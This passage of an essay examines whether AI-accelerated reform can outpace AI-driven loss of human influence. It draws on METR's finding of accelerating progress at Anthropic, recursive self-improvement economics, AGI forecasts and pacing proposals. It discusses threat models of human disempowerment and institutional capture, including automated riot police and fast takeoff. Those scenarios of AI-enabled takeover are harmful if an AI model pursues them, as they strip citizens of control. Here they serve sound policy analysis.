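A faster reform can still be late if the change it is meant to control speeds up even more. Suppose a reform has to be finished before companies replace their workers, and that at the present pace the reform would take ten years and the replacement fifteen. Steps that move at human speed take up four years of the reform but only three of the replacement, because a company needs fewer people's consent. If AI makes the rest of both ten times faster, the reform takes 4.6 years and the replacement 4.2, so the reform is about five months late instead of five years early. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) describes this kind of race, in which robots could spread through the economy faster than states can track, regulate and absorb them.

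Companies also have bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues studied software producers, and Bryan's sticky institutions include firms' managers and working habits. If human review and old routines slow the use of AI in business, they also delay the replacement of workers and give reformers more time. The critics' argument therefore depends on the bottlenecks being worse in parliaments and courts than in companies. That is plausible, since a chief executive can order a change that would require a majority in a legislature, but none of these studies compares the two.

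Opponents of reform can also use AI. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. The board received more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan, a number its spokesperson called unusually high, and rejected the plan 7 to 5, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted in Government Technology, found that the comments came through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign.

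Two changed votes would have reversed the result, but nobody has shown that the comments changed any. Planning Magazine is also more cautious about AI's role, saying only that an AI platform may have helped generate the emails. A company could have organized a mass mailing without AI, as many have done.

AI makes such campaigns easier for both sides, but opponents have an advantage because they need to stop a reform at only one stage, while its supporters have to get it through all of them. Opponents can flood a consultation, propose hundreds of amendments or bring a series of lawsuits, and officials have to deal with all of it. Officials can make this harder by checking that commenters are real people. They can also give more weight to a randomly selected panel, such as the 41 people in Camden's trial on social care, because a panel is much harder to flood than a public inbox.

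### Hartzog and Silbey's argument

AI might also damage the institutions that reformers rely on, even if nobody intends it. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They mean the rule of law, universities, journalism and democracy, and they use "institution" broadly to include the shared norms and values of a whole field.

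Hartzog and Silbey describe three kinds of damage that AI does to institutions. First, people who hand skilled work to AI lose practice, and nobody passes the knowledge on to the next employee. Second, automated decisions remove chances for somebody to stop and object. For example, a patient whose insurer uses AI to reject a bill may learn that the cost has gone up but not why. Third, people who deal with agreeable machines instead of colleagues get less practice at handling disagreement. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disobeyed orders by not reporting a false warning of American missiles, as an example of the judgement an institution loses when it replaces people.

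If they are right, AI strengthens the delay objection, because courts and legislatures that had lost skill and public confidence would take longer to reform and would be less able to resist losing influence in the meantime.

Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires Hartzog and Silbey's paper but wants "generative" added to its title, because the criticism applies to current AI and not to every kind that people might build. Hartzog and Silbey do limit their main claim to AI as currently designed, although they also call the damage inevitable once AI is everywhere. A reviewer on Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend new work, praises the paper's focus but says that even people unenthusiastic about AI may disagree with much of it.

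Trials of AI in deliberation show that designers can build reflection and objections into the process. Li and colleagues' chatbot added a moment of reflection before a discussion, and the Habermas Machine asked participants to criticize its drafts. But the trials lasted minutes or hours, and a loss of skill might take years to appear.

Hartzog and Silbey do not have long-term evidence either. Some of their evidence concerns individuals, such as a survey in which office workers reported thinking less critically when they used generative AI, and it does not follow that a whole court or university will decline. Their paper also describes institutions defending themselves. When Lexis and other legal databases offered law schools cheap access in return for training students on their products, universities responded by building free public databases of law.

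Institutions could protect their skills in a similar way, though this would slow them down somewhat. A court that used AI to sort its filings could have clerks sort a random tenth without it, so that they stayed in practice and could notice when the system made mistakes. The court would give up about a tenth of the time AI had saved.

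## How the answer depends on AI timelines and takeoff speed

Critics and proponents could agree that AI would shorten a ten-year reform to 4.6 years and still disagree about whether that is fast enough. Their answers depend on separate estimates of AI timelines and takeoff speed. Timelines mainly determine how long people can prepare before strong tools for reform exist, and takeoff speed mainly determines how long people can use those tools before the point of no return.

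Buterin's safety critics estimated three years until AGI and three more until superintelligence. On that schedule, a reform that takes 4.6 years succeeds if present AI is already good enough for the research and drafting involved, because reformers have all six years. It fails if tools that good arrive only with AGI, because reformers then have only three years to use them.

Present AI is somewhere in between. AI agents can already draft a by-law and sort thousands of comments, but in experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, agents representing different people mishandled a shared food order. In the cases below, "strong tools" means AI that does all the compressible work of a reform ten times faster than people do.

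### How faster AI progress shortens the window

Proponents can reply to the delay objection that AI keeps improving, so the tools for reform will improve too. But the same progress may bring the point of no return closer. Suppose the window would last eight years at a given rate of AI progress. With a tenfold speed-up, the reform takes 4.6 years and finishes with more than three years to spare. Now suppose AI progresses twice as fast. The window shrinks to four years, and the better tools do the compressible work a hundred times faster. The reform takes

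4 + (6 ÷ 100) = 4.06 years

and finishes about three weeks late. Making the tools ten times better saved only half a year, because most of the remaining time was human-paced, while reformers lost four years of the window.

This example assumes that AI's abilities alone determine when the window closes. But an army has to buy automated weapons and learn to maintain them before it can do without soldiers, and companies have to reorganize before they can do without most of their staff. Doubling the speed of AI progress halves the window only if governments and companies also adopt AI twice as fast. Evidence about how quickly people adopt AI is therefore relevant, along with evidence about how quickly it is improving.

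### The acceleration at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's researchers had worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including results for unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate of improvement on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9-fold (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

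METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but considers that number very uncertain. Researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants.

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

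Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared four measures of AI ability. On three, models that reason step by step before answering were improving two to three times as fast as earlier kinds. The fourth, based on unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration.

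Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that AI research meets it when one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The policy applies if the company observes such a doubling or expects one. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models. It did not say which future models or when it expected the acceleration.

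Anthropic had reason not to wait for observations. A week earlier, it had admitted that it had sometimes identified an acceleration only after it happened. Its August risk report had put the speed-up at less than twofold, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted version. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

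This is a warning for legislatures that follow MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion to pass laws in advance that take effect when AI reaches a trigger. Even the company with the best data had trouble recognizing a doubling when it happened, and an outside body that had to wait for published benchmark results would recognize it even later. If the window were two years, a trigger that came six months late would use up a quarter of it, so such a law should probably let an independent body act on a well-supported forecast.

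### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's findings as a sign that time is running out. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He thinks full RSI would arrive in less than a year if the trend continued, though he accepts that bottlenecks or a decision to stop could prevent it.

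A doubling does not have to lead to a much faster takeoff, however. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gained per point of AI ability × points gained from better algorithms > 1.

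They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last quantity, because models gain about 6.5 points on an index of AI ability whenever algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. One extra point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8, therefore has to make research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

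In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after the models' scores had risen by roughly 16 points. That is only 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, though they think the effect of each point is growing. A roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points would have met their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In informal polls in October, staff put their gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold. That doesn't show that Anthropic has met the condition, because METR regards the polls as very weak evidence and the newer models also score higher, so the gain came over more than 16 points.

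Better judgement about which experiments to run could also strengthen the loop. Research could stall if AI writes code well but chooses poor experiments, or if laboratories run short of computing power to test ideas. As evidence on AI's judgement, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

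These results concern AI research, where an experiment may finish overnight. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, without improving nearly as fast at messier work. Slower progress on messier work could delay AI that would help reformers negotiate or understand local politics, but also AI that can replace most workers. If both were delayed equally, the window for reform would open and close later but stay the same length.

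Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to fear a fast takeoff. Rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. The point of no return might then come before most people had lost their economic importance.

### Forecasts of when strong AI will arrive

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal. He uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. On 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, a lower standard than Hassabis's.

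On either forecast, strong reform tools could well exist by the end of the decade. But neither forecast covers how much time people would have to use them. Even if Hassabis is right about 2029, they could have a few months or thirty years.

Forecasts that bear on takeoff have varied more. In an August 2025 METR survey, AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and experienced forecasters an 8 percent chance, that growth in the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was predicting a different event, but he and the survey respondents were all judging how much AI research AI could soon do.

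### Narayanan and Kapoor on the limits of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a much slower transition, in which AI transforms the economy over decades even if laboratories keep making rapid progress. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them, and both of these from people's adoption of the products. They expect adoption to be slow because companies have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and change their rules, as factories did with electric motors. In fields where errors are dangerous, such as medicine, regulators and users also want evidence of safety before they rely on a new system.

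Their position allows for faster change in some circumstances. In a joint article published in November 2025, they and several contributors to *AI 2027* agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody developed a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if people deployed it in the near future. The two sides still disagreed about how likely that was.

METR's findings are less damaging to this view than they may seem, because METR measured how quickly models improved, while Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about use. Some evidence for that claim comes from a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three. Executives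 may be poor forecasters, and AI has advanced a great deal since they answered, but their companies had clearly not reorganized around it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI adoption will be slow, people will keep their economic importance for longer, and reformers could easily have 15 years or more. But institutions would also be slow to adopt the tools for reform. A ministry that takes ten years to trust AI with its accounts is unlikely to trust an AI mediator with its legislation any sooner. Slow adoption helps reformers only if courts, councils and parliaments adopt their tools before companies and armies adopt the systems that replace people.

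Slow adoption also protects citizens better against some routes to disempowerment than others. Millions of firms would have to change before a government could get most of its revenue from AI profits, but automating the riot police requires only one buyer. A determined government may also accept failures that a hospital would not. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy could therefore still expect little time to legislate on automated force.

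### Four cases for a ten-year reform

In the cases below, strong tools arrive either 3 or 15 years after the end of 2026, and the window is either 2 or 15 years. The reform is the illustrative one from earlier, which takes ten years without AI and 4.6 with it. The last column shows what happens if people begin now and never use AI.

| Strong tools arrive | Point of no return | Begun when tools arrive, without AI | Begun when tools arrive, with AI | Begun now, without AI |
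|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2031 (2-year window) | 2039, too late | 2034, too late | 2036, too late |
| 2029 | 2044 (15-year window) | 2039, in time | 2034, in time | 2036, in time |
| 2041 | 2043 (2-year window) | 2051, too late | 2046, too late | 2036, in time |
| 2041 | 2056 (15-year window) | 2051, in time | 2046, in time | 2036, in time |

If the tools arrive in 2029 and the window is two years, a critic should conclude that tools can't speed up this reform enough and that societies need to slow AI down. A proponent should agree about the reform, but could still use AI for smaller changes. AI would shorten a four-year change, such as a new procedure inside one agency, to 1.8 years if it could speed up the same share of the work as in the larger reform.

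Meeting the deadline here would take a lot of preparation. If people completed two of the four years of human-paced work before the tools arrived, the remaining work would take 2.6 years and miss the deadline by about seven months. To meet it, they would have to complete more than 2.6 years of the human-paced work in the three years before the tools arrive. That would be very difficult, since legislators cannot vote on a design that nobody has worked out.

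If the tools arrive in 2029 and the window lasts 15 years, the delay objection fails for this reform, and a critic who maintains it should give a specific reason why the reform would take longer than ten years. But a proponent can't credit AI with meeting the deadline, because ordinary politics would also finish in time. AI's contribution is to allow more attempts. Reformers could make three attempts of 4.6 years each in 13.8 years, compared with one attempt without AI. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, three attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 50 percent to 88 percent.

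**Tools in 2041 and a 2-year window.** Reformers who waited for the tools would fail, but those who began in 2026 would finish five years before the tools existed. A critic is right that AI won't save the reform, and a proponent who recommends waiting for better AI is giving dangerous advice. Both should want to start now with existing methods. A long timeline is most valuable in this case because it gives people time to act without the tools.

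**Tools in 2041 and a 15-year window.** Neither side should rest its case on AI, since reformers have 30 years to complete a ten-year reform. The remaining obstacle is political. Only one of the Chartists' six demands, the abolition of the property qualification, was met within 30 years.

A reform that begins when strong tools arrive takes 4.6 years with AI's speed-up and 10 years without it, so the speed-up decides the outcome only if the window is between those two lengths. If people have already completed two years of the human-paced work, both times fall by two years, and the range becomes 2.6 to 8 years.

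Someone who is unsure about takeoff could use these ranges to judge the value of the tools. Suppose they think every window from 0 to 20 years is equally likely. The reform then has a 50 percent chance of finishing in time without AI and 77 percent with it. Completing two years of the human-paced work in advance raises the second figure to 87 percent. The equal odds are invented, and someone who expects a window of less than three years would get much lower numbers. But the example shows that preparation and AI can be worth combining even when neither guarantees success.

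### What changes if the reform takes longer

The ten-year length matters more than it may appear. Suppose a reform would take 20 years without AI, with the same proportion of human-paced work. It would take

8 + (12 ÷ 10) = 9.2 years

with AI. A 15-year window, which was long enough for the shorter reform without any help, would now be long enough only with AI. The range in which AI decides the outcome moves to between 9.2 and 20 years.

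A reform that would take 47 years without AI, the median delay of the Chartists' five successes, would still take almost 22 years with AI and would miss a 15-year window. If AI shortens other reforms by the same proportion, only those that would otherwise take less than about 33 years can happen within 15.

The proportions are also probably less favourable for longer reforms. A reform that takes 47 years seldom needs 28 years of research. Most of the extra time is spent overcoming opposition, which AI may do little to shorten, so 22 years is probably too low. A critic who expects the important reforms to resemble the Chartists' demands can therefore reject the proponents' case even if takeoff is fairly slow. A proponent would have to show that such reforms can be split into smaller parts that people can pass sooner, as American states did with the secret ballot.

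### Making the window longer

Takeoff speed is partly a choice. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended a general waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

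Suppose a two-year window contains four generations of models and each wait delays the next generation by the full length of the wait. Fourteen-day waits would extend the window by only 56 days. Ninety-day waits would extend it by almost a year, to nearly three years, which would be long enough for a reform that needed 2.6 years. The gain would be smaller if researchers kept making progress with older models during the waits, and there would be no gain if a rival without a waiting period took the lead.

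In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked people to "make wise use of the time we gain". Legislatures could use that time for reform. They would benefit most if they had already done the slow work, since an extra year is enough only for reforms that are within a year of finishing.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that Amodei's plan is far too modest. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will require many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, he wants the United States to pause AI research and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. If Lifland's plan worked, it could extend a 2-year window to 15 years, long enough to complete the ten-year reform without AI's help. But the agreement is itself a reform with steps that move at human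 speed, and it would have to come before the others.

### Disagreements about AI that look like disagreements about history

When a critic cites the 260 years between Gutenberg and the Statute of Anne and a proponent cites Community Notes, they may be disagreeing about takeoff speed rather than about how quickly institutions change. One way to find out is to ask both whether a ten-year reform would succeed if there were 15 years to complete it. If the critic says yes, more research on printing will not settle the argument, because the critic's claim is that there will be much less time.

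Sidley claims that printing gave institutions time that new technologies do not. For AI, this claim depends on timelines, because the dates of early presses provide no evidence about how much time AI will allow. Buterin's exchange with his safety critics was also mostly about AI timelines.

If organizations usually take decades to adopt a powerful technology, AI may also take decades to replace workers and soldiers, which would leave more time for reform. Critics who cite the slow spread of electric motors to argue that parliaments will adopt reform tools slowly therefore need to explain why employers would adopt AI at once. Proponents also need to explain the difference if they expect parliaments to move quickly and companies slowly.

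Other disagreements are about history and politics. Two people who both expect a 15-year window may differ about whether a law on the ownership of AI profits would take ten years, like the illustrative reform, or 47, like the Chartists' median. Records of how long legislatures took to pass similar laws might settle that question, but forecasts by Hassabis or Legg can't.

### Which use of AI transforms society first

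The length of the window depends on whether useful tools arrive before people lose influence. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) addresses a broader version of this question and argues that the answer matters at least as much as AI timelines. It describes three paths, which have quite different implications for the delay objection.

In what Forethought calls a silent intelligence explosion, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough in AI research very quickly produces superintelligence. When it arrived, courts and parliaments would look much as they do now. Reformers would get strong tools at almost the same time as they faced the danger, so they could have almost no time to use them, and the critics would be right. Forethought thinks preparing a coordinated slowdown would be worth trying in this scenario, but that people should leave most other preparations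 until later.

In a turbocharged economy, AI agents take over work in many industries before any such explosion. Many people lose their jobs, and some owners become extremely rich. Governments may fall behind private companies, but voters would care much more about AI. If mass unemployment forced legislatures to act, reformers with a finished proposal could use the opportunity. By the time anyone designed one from scratch, the owners might already have too much influence.

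Proponents' case is strongest if AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Forethought expects that people would then understand their situation better and might be able to deliberate on a very large scale before more powerful agents arrived. The opportunity to change institutions would come early, perhaps while governments still depended on citizens for taxes and military service. But the same systems could mislead people, so this order of development helps only if the tools are trustworthy.

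Forethought doubts that the silent path is the most likely, because current systems already seem close to being able to transform some activities and large jumps in technology are rare. In notes to the newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, Forethought adds that people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. An AI assistant could recommend a new tool and set it up for its user, and an automated forecasting system could influence millions of people even if only journalists used it.

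The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging for proponents. AI had already helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, partly through unreleased models, but no city seemed to have combined the available tools into one process for making rules. AI's contribution to its own development was ahead of its contribution to government, as critics fear. This gap does not prove that the world is on the silent path, because the research still depended on people and AI was also affecting other kinds of work.

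Forethought thinks people can change the order in which technologies arrive by investing in some sooner than others. Suppose strong reform tools would arrive in 2030 and the point of no return in 2034, which is too short a window for a reform that takes 4.6 years. If funders brought the tools forward to 2029 without moving the later date, the window would be five years, long enough for the reform. Faster progress in AI generally might bring both dates forward by a year and leave the window at four years. Reformers therefore gain most from work on tools that do little to speed up AI research, such as software that lets a court test whether police robots obey its orders.
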